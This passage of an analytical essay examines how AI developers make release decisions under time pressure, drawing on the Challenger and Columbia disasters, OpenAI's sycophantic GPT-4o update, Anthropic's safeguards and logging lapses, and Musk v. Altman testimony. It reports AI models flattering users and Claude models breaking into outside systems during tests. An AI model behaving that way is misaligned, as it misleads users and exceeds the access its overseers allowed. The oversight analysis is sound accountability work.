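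The night before that flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. On a conference call, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineer Roger Boisjoly had no figures to prove the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it safe. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, made what the investigators call a "management risk decision" without letting the engineers vote, and withdrew the recommendation.

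The decision to launch Challenger was close to a considered one. People with authority weighed launching against delaying, and they knew that their engineers were worried and lacked good data. They fell short mainly in considering the remaining risk, because they thought earlier reviews had already settled the problem with the seals. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, compared such launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators thought the comparison relied on hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, and NASA's managers didn't see the danger that way.

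Vaughan's account makes it hard to separate decisions neatly from defaults, because it describes a series of decisions that added up to a default. NASA decided to accept each new kind of damage, but nobody ever decided on the overall change from allowing no erosion to letting gas reach the second seal.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose it tests one model for six weeks, then gives each of the next five models one week less than the one before, making a properly considered decision each time. For a flaw that takes eight weeks to find on average, the chance of catching it falls from 53% to 46%, then to 39%, 31%, 22% and 12%. No single cut lowers the chance by more than about ten percentage points, but together they lower it by 41, and nobody accepted a drop of that size. If the next model also gets one week, its testing won't look compressed compared with the previous model's.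 To catch the drift, managers would have to compare each testing period with a fixed baseline, such as the original six weeks, as well as with the last launch.

A sensible rule change can be hard to distinguish from one of these steps. In October 2024, in a policy log begun the year before, Anthropic (2023) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late under its three-month rule. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. That is a good reason, and Anthropic gave it openly. But NASA's drift also began with relaxing a standard after missing it, so it matters whether the next miss leads to another extension.

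NASA also had an advantage over AI developers because its boosters came back from each flight with visible damage that engineers could examine. When an AI developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, it has no such evidence to examine, and the shorter schedule may seem justified.

The condition of authority works best when one identifiable person accepts the risk. More signatures wouldn't necessarily help. Everyone responsible had to sign NASA's flight reviews, and the Columbia investigators concluded that this in effect made no one accountable.

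### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Decision-makers at OpenAI also once gave good numbers more weight than experts' unease. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, or too eager to please. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update scored well on the company's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of them and compared their reactions. But some expert testers, who chat with each new version before launch, thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their impressions, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. A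 week after the release, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI could have anticipated why the good numbers were misleading. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The A/B test also measured approval, so the update's sycophancy probably helped it pass. None of the company's launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

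Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a similar account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found this version felt off.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters place this before the launch but give no date. If they are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than it admitted.

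OpenAI gave its reasons only after the launch, which would normally make them suspect. They are more believable than most because they make the company look bad and employees confirmed the outline. They describe a real choice, made before release, about whether to launch or hold back. But OpenAI doesn't identify who made the decision or mention any statement of the remaining risk, so the public evidence doesn't establish that the decision met all five conditions.

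Neither account blames a shortened test, and listening to the testers would have taken no extra time.

A bad outcome doesn't by itself prove that a decision was wrong. If Arden accepts a 2% risk at each launch for good reasons, about one launch in 50 will still go badly. OpenAI faulted its own decision because it had the testers' impressions before the launch and gave them too little weight. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar problem in 1986, when they had a well-founded worry but no numbers to support it.

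OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. But its immediate fix was incomplete, because it went back to a version from late March, and Altman described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic also released a model, Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it responded to that uncertainty by applying its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

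According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to protect its next most advanced model more strictly, even if it didn't yet know whether this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to improve them through use. That model, Opus 4, then did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

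The main new safeguard was a set of AI classifiers that checked users' questions and Opus 4's answers, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It admitted that the safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect", and said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

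Anthropic published its reasons with the launch, named an alternative (its ordinary safeguards) and described some of what could still go wrong. It came closer than OpenAI did in April to showing the public a considered decision, although it also wrote "we decided" without naming anyone.

The decision was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic's own policy required the higher standard for any model it hadn't shown to be far enough below the danger level, so it had little choice if it wanted to launch before finishing the tests. On May 14, shortly before the launch, Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders at the company. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

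Anthropic also had an easier choice than OpenAI, because it could add safeguards and still launch, while OpenAI, by its own account, was choosing between launching and holding back. Extra safeguards can replace a missing test only if someone knows which danger the test was for; filters against biological weapons, for example, would not have reduced sycophancy.

The Opus 4 launch may not have involved compressed testing. Anthropic attributed the unfinished work to the difficulty of judging a model so close to a threshold, and its account doesn't mention pressure from a launch date. Its choice is still a useful example for a developer short of time, because Anthropic treated an unanswered question as a reason for more protection.

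### Whether intent matters if the risk is the same

Arden and Brook released equally risky models. Someone harmed by a flaw that both companies missed would gain nothing from learning that Arden's chief executive had thought carefully about the risk. Why, then, should the public care how a company arrived at one week of testing?

For a single launch, this objection is largely right. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous a model is should ask what the tests covered and what the results were. A signed decision does not make the model safer and can give false comfort. The Columbia investigators thought NASA's many boards and panels had made people too confident before both shuttle disasters.

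The difference appears over many launches, because a company that weighs the risk will sometimes choose to wait. Suppose Arden and Brook each develop 100 models and have time for only one week of testing before each planned launch. Ten of the models are close to a danger level and have a 20% chance of containing the eight-week flaw. The other 90 have a 2% chance. Brook launches everything on time and releases about 3.4 flawed models on average. Arden delays the ten risky models to give them the full six weeks, and releases about 2.5.

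This delays Arden's releases by 50 weeks in total, and the benefit depends on whether Arden can recognize the risky models. If it can't, it may delay the wrong ones. NASA regularly grounded shuttles over problems it considered serious, sometimes for months, but it didn't consider the O-ring problem serious enough to ground them.

Arden also has an advantage after each launch, because it knows which 12 evaluations it skipped. It can finish them while the model is in use, watch for the dangers they would have covered, and withdraw the model if the biologists find something. Brook can do the same only if someone first notices that the tests are missing.

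## Which records would tell a decision from a default

An investigator who compared only the test reports of Arden and Brook, the two hypothetical developers, would find no difference. She would need the companies' internal records to learn which chief executive had weighed the risk.

The table lists ten such records in roughly the order a release produces them. The last column describes a company that first gave its reasons after the launch, whatever happened before it.

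| Record | Considered risk decision | Unrecorded default | After-the-fact justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated test plan | An original plan, then a revised one that lists the cuts | An original plan that nobody revised, or start dates that moved without comment | A plan from after the launch that matches exactly what testers did |
| Launch calendar, with its edit history | A named person reviews the date after hearing of the delay | Training dates slip, the launch date stays and nobody comments | The company describes a review that the edit history doesn't contain |
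| Exception record | An entry from before launch with the cut test, reason, approver, substitute and deadline | No entry | A complete entry from after the launch |
| Identifiers of the tested and released checkpoints | They match, or a note from before launch explains the difference | They differ and nobody noted it | The company calls them similar but made no comparison before launch |
| Test logs | Finished tests, and a note beside each one that testers skipped | Tests that stop partway or never start, with no explanation | Runs from after the launch that the company cites as grounds for it |
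| Times when the review body got the results and signed off | Enough time to read them, and a sign-off before launch that mentions the gaps | A sign-off within minutes, after the launch or with no mention of gaps | A sign-off with a date earlier than the file's creation |
| Written dissent and replies | The decision-maker answers objections before launch | Objections never leave the testing team | Replies begin after a complaint or news story |
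| Fallback plan | A trigger, an alternative and a responsible person, on file before the results | No plan, or a vague intention | A plan that nobody mentioned in writing until after the launch |
| Notice to the board | Directors hear before launch what testers skipped | Directors hear that the launch is on schedule | Directors get a briefing after criticism |
| Postponed tests | Testers finish them by the deadline and someone acts on the results | Nobody runs them, or someone notices the gap by chance | Testers run them after a complaint, and the company cites clean results as its reason for launching |

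An order to meet the launch date would look like a default in most records. The calendar or the messages would show the difference, because they would include someone with authority refusing to move the launch.

Few companies would match every row of one column. Arden's chief executive might have forgotten to tell the board, and Brook's testers might have kept excellent logs. Some rows also matter more than others. Without the original test plan, nobody can measure what the developer cut. The calendar's edit history is probably the hardest record to explain away, because at Brook it would contain five changes to the training end date and none to the launch date.

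### Tracing schedule pressure at NASA

The investigators of the Columbia disaster found a similar pattern in NASA's paperwork. They examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* (2003).

Several NASA employees told investigators, unprompted, about pressure to meet February 19, 2004, the planned launch date of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, wasn't going to the station, but by then a delay to any shuttle flight could push back the others, and managers wanted to use Columbia for a station mission next. The date had been realistic when NASA approved it in 2001, and managers had assumed they could move it if necessary.

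The schedules came from monthly briefings to NASA's head. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the days to spare before the Node 2 launch typically took up more than half of the slides. In charts from December 2002, managers listed how they had recovered lost days, including by reducing inspection requirements and narrowing some tests. On another slide, they estimated that the launch would most likely fall between March 19 and April 19, but kept February 19 as the target.

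An email of September 20, 2002, gave new dates for the four launches before the Node 2 deadline and stated that the Node 2 launch itself "remains 2/19/04".

Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes Admiral Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. Interviews alone would have left the investigators with one group's word against the other's. They concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the workers.

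Managers knew about the cuts and showed them to the head of the agency, so these records don't describe a pure default. But the charts reproduced in the investigators' report show only days gained and lost, not how much danger each cut added. The investigators thought that small risks had accumulated until managers no longer knew the total. An AI developer could likewise keep a list of skipped tests, with names and dates, and still have no record that anyone weighed the risk of skipping them.

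Seven flight controllers lacked current certifications during Columbia's last mission. Investigators couldn't tell whether managers had been willing to delay the recertification or had been too busy to notice that the deadlines had passed. A one-line exception record would have shown whether the lapse was a decision or a default.

After foam from the space shuttle's fuel tank struck a booster in October 2002, managers asked for a study of the cause but set its deadline after the next launch, and later let it slip past Columbia's launch too. At the review before the first of those launches, they accepted an argument that the foam was no threat to safety. Linda Ham, a senior manager, attended and didn't question it. On January 21, 2003, with Columbia in orbit after its own foam strike, she wrote in an email that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". The email is a contemporaneous record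 of what she thought that day, but a recollection of what she thought at the earlier review.

The investigators concluded that NASA's commitment to the February date influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch. They were more cautious about the two foam strikes, writing that the commitment "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled them. Documents can show that people knew they were under pressure much more easily than they can show that the pressure changed a particular judgment. OpenAI's files on GPT-4o might have the same limit.

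### Exception records at banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. They normally have experts validate a model before its first use, but when they can't wait for that to finish, they have a routine for using the model anyway.

The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current US advice, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on April 17, 2026. It accepts that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators add that good documentation helps a bank track exceptions, but they don't prescribe what each record should contain.

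Arden could have written an entry of this kind in a few lines. Arden could have explained that there was no time for the trial with biologists before launch because training ended five weeks late, and that four days before release the chief executive approved leaving the trial out. The entry could also have included Arden's plan to block detailed questions about growing viruses until the trial was complete, and a commitment that the head of testing would report the results within six weeks.

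The deadline may be the most useful part, because a colleague can search the register for overdue entries without understanding any biology, and managers can count how many exceptions are open at once. If Arden kept extending the same deadline, the register would also show that a temporary exception had become normal, as happened with NASA's O-ring waivers.

The regulators also call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get something changed. An exception that only the launch manager has seen wouldn't meet that standard.

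The bank guidance works better as a template than as a precedent. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the main 2011 guidance and a booklet from the Comptroller's Handbook among the documents that regulators withdrew, so older accounts of what regulators expect from banks may be out of date.

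### Checkpoints, logs and objections at AI companies

A developer can identify a checkpoint exactly by computing a hash, a short code derived from the model's file. The code changes if even one number in the file does. If testers log the hash with each result, anyone with access can later check whether the company released the version they tested.

Even plain names for model versions help readers see what was tested. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI distinguished GPT-4-early from GPT-4-launch. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and they tested early versions and precursors of the launch model. OpenAI dated its own adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch to March 10, 2023, four days before the release. Readers can therefore tell that the outside experts' months of testing covered earlier versions. The GPT-4o system card doesn't identify the checkpoint used in the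 final round of tests, so readers can't tell which version those tests covered.

Test logs are useful only if the system keeps them and someone reads them. Anthropic has disclosed failures of both kinds.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers.

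Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used a Claude model to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a report rating the risk from its models as very low. It later admitted that the report hadn't considered the contractor platforms, and changed the February rating to low. Although the original rating appeared in a formal report, it was a default for these platforms, because Anthropic couldn't have decided to accept a risk it hadn't considered. The omission was unrelated to short testing, however, and Anthropic corrected the rating itself.

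The second failure involved hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Haste can therefore weaken a review of logs as much as it can weaken the tests.

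The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident the company had described to the office, from April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had the transcripts throughout but did not begin reviewing them until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An investigator therefore needs to know when somebody opened a log as well as when the system created it.

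In the October 2024 entry disclosing that evaluations were three days late, Anthropic also admitted several smaller lapses. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the company's policy. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

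The evidence for these lapses differs in quality. Anthropic says its internal Capability Report had already disclosed the missing techniques, so people inside the company could have known about them when they judged the model. It says the three-day delay happened because its teams were improving the tests. That may well be true, but the public entry doesn't show when this reason was first recorded, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone approved the delay beforehand.

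Public reports rarely include internal objections. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is an exception. The company let a Claude model read internal messages and documents, then published the model's critique of the draft. The model wrote that the decision to raise one risk rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", and that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing two of them in more detail, but it published the report anyway. One public document therefore contains the objection, the reply and the decision to go ahead, although the critic was Anthropic's own model and spent 24 minutes on the review.

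In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than its best released model, had not been through the full set of tests that precedes a release. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because Model 2 had no launch date, its testing was incomplete rather than compressed. If Anthropic later decides to release it, outsiders can use the August disclosure as a dated starting point for asking which tests the company completed.

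### Why timing matters more than wording

Suppose an investigator finds a memo that reads, "We have reviewed the shortened tests and accept the remaining risk." If the chief executive wrote it after the launch, it can't have influenced the release.

A memo dated before a launch isn't enough, though, because people can write one for show. On the evening before Brook's release, a company lawyer could write a two-page memo listing the missing tests, discussing a delay and putting the remaining risk at 2%. The chief executive could sign it without reading it. Brook would then appear to meet all five conditions of a considered decision.

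The memo's history might show that the launch was a default rather than a decision. Perhaps the first draft put the risk at 10%, and the lawyer lowered the estimate without any new test results. Perhaps nobody on the testing team contributed, the chief executive had the file open for 40 seconds, and no one ever scheduled the postponed tests. The investigator would learn more from these facts than from how well the memo is written.

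A late memo can also be honest. If Arden's chief executive had written up his reasons a week after launch, his account would be supported by a calendar invitation, an email with the list of 12 tests attached, or a short message after the meeting saying "we talked it through and we're going ahead."

Witnesses can help, but less reliably. The committee that proposed the federal evidence rules lists perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in judging a witness's testimony, in notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A message from the week of the launch largely removes the problem of memory, though its writer may still have misunderstood the situation or described it poorly.

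Companies sometimes publish a report's version history. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and revised it three days later. In the changelog, the company explained that red teamers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. Without the changelog, later readers wouldn't know that the first version had been unclear about this.

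After reviewing part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. It listed the differences and recommended that readers rely on the original.

Timestamps can also mislead. Copying a file may give it a new creation date, and a company could change the dates on its own servers. Copies held by others are harder for the company to change, so an investigator should ask outside testers, directors and business partners for theirs. For instance, if the joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed a release, Microsoft should have some of the same documents as OpenAI.

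### What a missing record proves

If the investigator asks Brook for an exception record and gets nothing, certain conditions must be met before US federal courts allow the inference that nobody decided to shorten the tests.

Evidence rules generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803(6), as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record or supplied its information at or near the time it happened, and the business must have made such records as a regular practice. A one-off memo that a lawyer writes after a complaint fits these conditions poorly.

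Under Rule 803(7), a party may use a missing entry to prove that something didn't happen, but only if the business regularly kept records of that kind and nothing suggests that the gap is untrustworthy. North Carolina's version requires that the business regularly made and preserved such records, according to the UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]*. If Brook's messages disappear after 30 days, finding none a year later is very weak evidence that none were sent.

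The rule determines whether a jury may hear about the gap, not how much weight it deserves. Probability can help with that:

odds of a default after the search = odds before × (chance of no record after a default ÷ chance of no record after a considered decision)

Suppose a firm keeps a register of exceptions, and a skipped test is equally likely to reflect a considered decision or a default. Suppose also that considered decisions go unrecorded 10% of the time and defaults 95% of the time, the other 5% being tests that someone logged although nobody had accepted the risk. If the register has no entry for the test, the odds of a default rise from even to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

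If the firm keeps no such register, 80% of considered decisions might go unrecorded. Finding no record in the same search then raises the chance of a default to only about 54%.

A poor search also weakens the inference. If the firm keeps a register but the investigator finds only half of the entries that exist, she will miss many real decisions:

| Situation | Considered decisions with no record found, per 100 | Defaults with no record found, per 100 | Chance that a missing record means a default |
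|---|---|---|---|
| Register, complete search | 10 | 95 | 90% |
| Register, search that finds half the entries | 55 | 97.5 | 64% |
| No register, complete search | 80 | 95 | 54% |

These numbers are invented, and they don't cover cases where a manager orders the team to meet the date without weighing the risk. Suppose such orders are as common as each of the other two outcomes and also go unrecorded 95% of the time. With a register and a complete search, a missing record then leaves a 5% chance of a considered decision, a 47.5% chance of an order and a 47.5% chance of a default. The missing record would be good evidence that nobody weighed the risk, but it wouldn't show whether somebody chose the shorter test.

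Several missing records aren't necessarily stronger evidence than one. If Brook never wrote anything down, the missing exception record, fallback plan and board notice all reflect that one habit. Multiplying the odds by 9.5 for each would count the habit three times.

The same calculation applies when investigators find a record. With a complete register, finding an entry raises the chance of a considered decision from 50% to about 95%. But if companies learn that investigators look for such entries, more of them will write one for show. If 30% of defaults had an entry instead of 5%, finding one would raise the chance only to 75%.

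For GPT-4o, the strength of the inference depends on which record is missing. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to document its decisions, to send the board appropriate papers without waiting for a request, and to share each case from the Safety Advisory Group's chair with the board and the Preparedness team. It would therefore be significant if a thorough search found no advisory group file. A missing exception record would be weaker evidence, because the framework didn't call for such records and GPT-4o was its first big test, so OpenAI may have had no regular practice of keeping them. The coordinated lawsuits are also in California's state courts, which have their own evidence rules.

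### Ten documents that would settle the GPT-4o case

Of these documents, the calendar's edit history and the April note on the fallback plan matter most. Together they could show whether anyone with the power to move the May 13 launch considered doing so.

1. The test plan from before anyone chose May 13 would establish how much testing OpenAI cut. If it allowed months, the Raines' lawyers are right about the size of the reduction. If it allowed ten days, the cut was small.
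2. The launch calendar's edit history would identify who chose the date and when. It would also show whether the date moved after Altman learned of Google's event, as the lawyers claim.
3. An exception record, or the Preparedness team's list of planned tests with every later change, would reveal which tests OpenAI dropped or shortened. The families would look for any that might have exposed the danger to vulnerable users.
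4. The identifiers of the tested, released and fallback versions, with their training dates, would decide whether the week's results applied to the model the public got. They would also help show how good a substitute the fallback was.
5. The logs of the final round of tests would settle whether the team finished before the launch. OpenAI used specially trained copies of the model in some evaluations, and the logs should identify the checkpoints behind them.
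6. The Safety Advisory Group's file, with the times it received the results and made its recommendation, would determine whether its review could have affected the launch.
7. Any messages in which safety staff asked Altman for more time would test the claim that he overruled them. His replies might show whether he thought about what the team would lose or simply told it to meet the date.
8. A note or message from April 2024 about the fallback plan would confirm that the plan existed before the tests. Ideally it would also say which results counted as alarming and whether leaders had discussed a delay.
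9. The papers that the board received before May 13 would establish whether directors knew about the one-week schedule. Under the framework, they should have been getting monthly reports since around the start of the year.
10. A list of unfinished tests from before the launch, with deadlines and later results, would prove that OpenAI knew what it still had to do. A list from July 2024, after the Washington Post's story, would prove much less.

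## What internal records and sworn testimony have shown so far

As far as press coverage shows, none of those ten documents had become public by early December 2026. Other parts of OpenAI's internal history have come out, mostly through lawsuits and leaked messages, but they concern releases and tests other than GPT-4o's.

Much of this evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, accused Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Release reviews were a side issue, but several witnesses described them under oath.

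The table lists the main episodes. "Safety board" means the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, and "directors" means the board that governs OpenAI.

| Episode | What the public has | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's assurance about GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Insiders' accounts, retold by a journalist | The safety board's approvals and the minutes of the directors' meeting |
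| Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India | Testimony from a former OpenAI employee | The date the model went live and the date of the safety board's review |
| The claim that lawyers had exempted a model from review | Mira Murati's sworn account | Her messages with Altman and with OpenAI's top lawyer |
| Employees' warnings about monitoring, 2026 | A newspaper's description of emails | The full email thread, with names and dates |
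| OpenAI's answers to California's subpoenas | The state's complaint | The subpoenas and everything OpenAI sent back |

### The GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, reportedly asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives these numbers in its summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders.

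Toner made the general accusation long before Musk's trial. In May 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reported her saying on a podcast that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. In 2026, she testified to a pattern of poor candor, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. So she didn't invent the complaint to help Musk, but the approvals themselves would be better evidence than interviews.

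It is unclear from the story why Altman was wrong. He may have known that two approvals were missing, or someone may have told him the reviews were almost done. Either way, directors who believed him didn't know about the risk of going ahead without those approvals, so they could not have accepted it. Toner could correct his claim without understanding the technology, because she only had to check whether all three approvals existed, and only one did.

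### The test in India

Microsoft also offered a GPT-4 model to people in India through its search engine Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the court about this, according to the news aggregator Neuronfeed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led the directors to remove Altman for a few days in November 2023.

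According to Tokenfeed, another aggregator, Campbell didn't consider the model especially dangerous and was more worried about the precedent. Perhaps Microsoft's staff judged the India test too small to need the safety board. A note from before the deployment would show whether they did.

In its 2023 paper for the British government, Microsoft wrote that the safety board had reviewed GPT-4. This may well be true, since Campbell's testimony is about the order of events. But a reader could easily have assumed that the review came before any public use.

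The episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighed launch risk, because Microsoft deployed the model. It is better evidence that a release could go ahead before a required review. It would be a case of compressed testing only if a launch date was the reason the review came late, and nothing in the testimony establishes that.

### Murati and the legal exemption

The most specific testimony about a release review came from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's technology chief when GPT-4o came out. In a video deposition shown to jurors on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

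Murati had checked at the time with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, according to a Verge article that Techyes reposted. Kwon's account didn't match Altman's, and Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory, a secondary source.

If that is right, the review took place because one executive doubted what she had heard and asked someone else, though its length and thoroughness are unknown. If she had not asked, the model might not have been reviewed, and the only evidence of that might have been her memory of a conversation.

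If the lawyers had granted an exemption, they could have sent her the reason in a two-line email, and she could have disputed it. With nothing in writing, she had to find out whether the exemption existed.

Her answer also has limits, because the lawyer asked what she understood, and she may not have heard what the legal department told Altman. Altman could have misunderstood a remark by Kwon or spoken to another lawyer. AI Directory's summary says Altman lied to her, but a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. A record of what Kwon said that week would be stronger evidence than Murati's later account of it.

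Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related." She had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her, and the exemption was one example of how he made her job harder. She wasn't accusing him of trying to release a dangerous model.

She may know more about GPT-4o than she has said in public. She was one of the leaders who agreed to the fallback plan in April 2024, according to the Preparedness team's anonymous representative. The Raines' lawyers could ask her under oath whether anyone in that discussion proposed a delay.

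### How far the Musk trial helps

The trial was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its shift toward profit, so a verdict for either side would not have determined whether Altman misled Murati or whether the India test broke a rule.

Altman testified in May that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Musk's lawyers then attacked Altman's credibility, citing the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Ars Technica titled its 2026 article on the questioning *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial*. Altman's general honesty may matter to jurors, but it doesn't establish which models had a safety review.

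Some of the exhibits also have little bearing on safety testing. During his brief removal in November 2023, Altman asked Murati by text whether things were moving "directionally good or bad," and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reported. The exchange is an excellent contemporaneous record of the fight over his job.

The witnesses are not fully independent of one another. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision to fire Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever supplied about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and his own explanations, which he sent as disappearing messages. He alleged, among other things, that Altman had deceived executives and directors about internal safety protocols.

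These details come from *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Former directors and the magazine both describe Altman as dishonest, but they may be relying partly on the same seventy pages. The magazine also drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, according to Tech Brew.

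The Slack messages could still be strong evidence, because people wrote them during the events. Sutskever's explanations deserve more caution because he compiled the memos to persuade other directors. He also testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The evidence about the GPT-4 approvals depends less on him, since Toner reportedly checked those approvals herself months before she received the memos.

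In her own deposition, Tasha McCauley, another former director, added to Toner's testimony about how little the two trusted Altman, according to a news report reposted by Sarkariforms. Her distrust helps explain the firing, but it doesn't show how any release was reviewed.

Some witnesses who criticized OpenAI had also supported Altman. In 2023, Campbell signed the letter calling for his return. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati backed his return because she thought the company might fall apart. Their reasons are consistent with what they said about the reviews, and their support for his return makes it hard to dismiss either woman as someone who had always wanted him gone.

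OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. It has also cited the law firm WilmerHale's outside review of the firing, which found that concerns about product safety did not motivate the directors' decision.

That finding is compatible with the testimony. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told them about safety reviews, without believing that any product is dangerous. WilmerHale's conclusion counts against the claim that the directors removed Altman to stop an unsafe launch, but it doesn't settle whether the safety board had approved one GPT-4 enhancement or three.

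All of these episodes appear to predate the GPT-4o launch, and the one about GPT-4's features also predates the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could have improved its reviews before the launch. The 2022 and 2023 evidence makes it more believable that OpenAI took a casual attitude to reviews in May 2024, but it can't establish what happened that month.

### The emails of 2026

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about the monitoring of the company's newest models during tests. They worried that the monitoring was too weak to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure.

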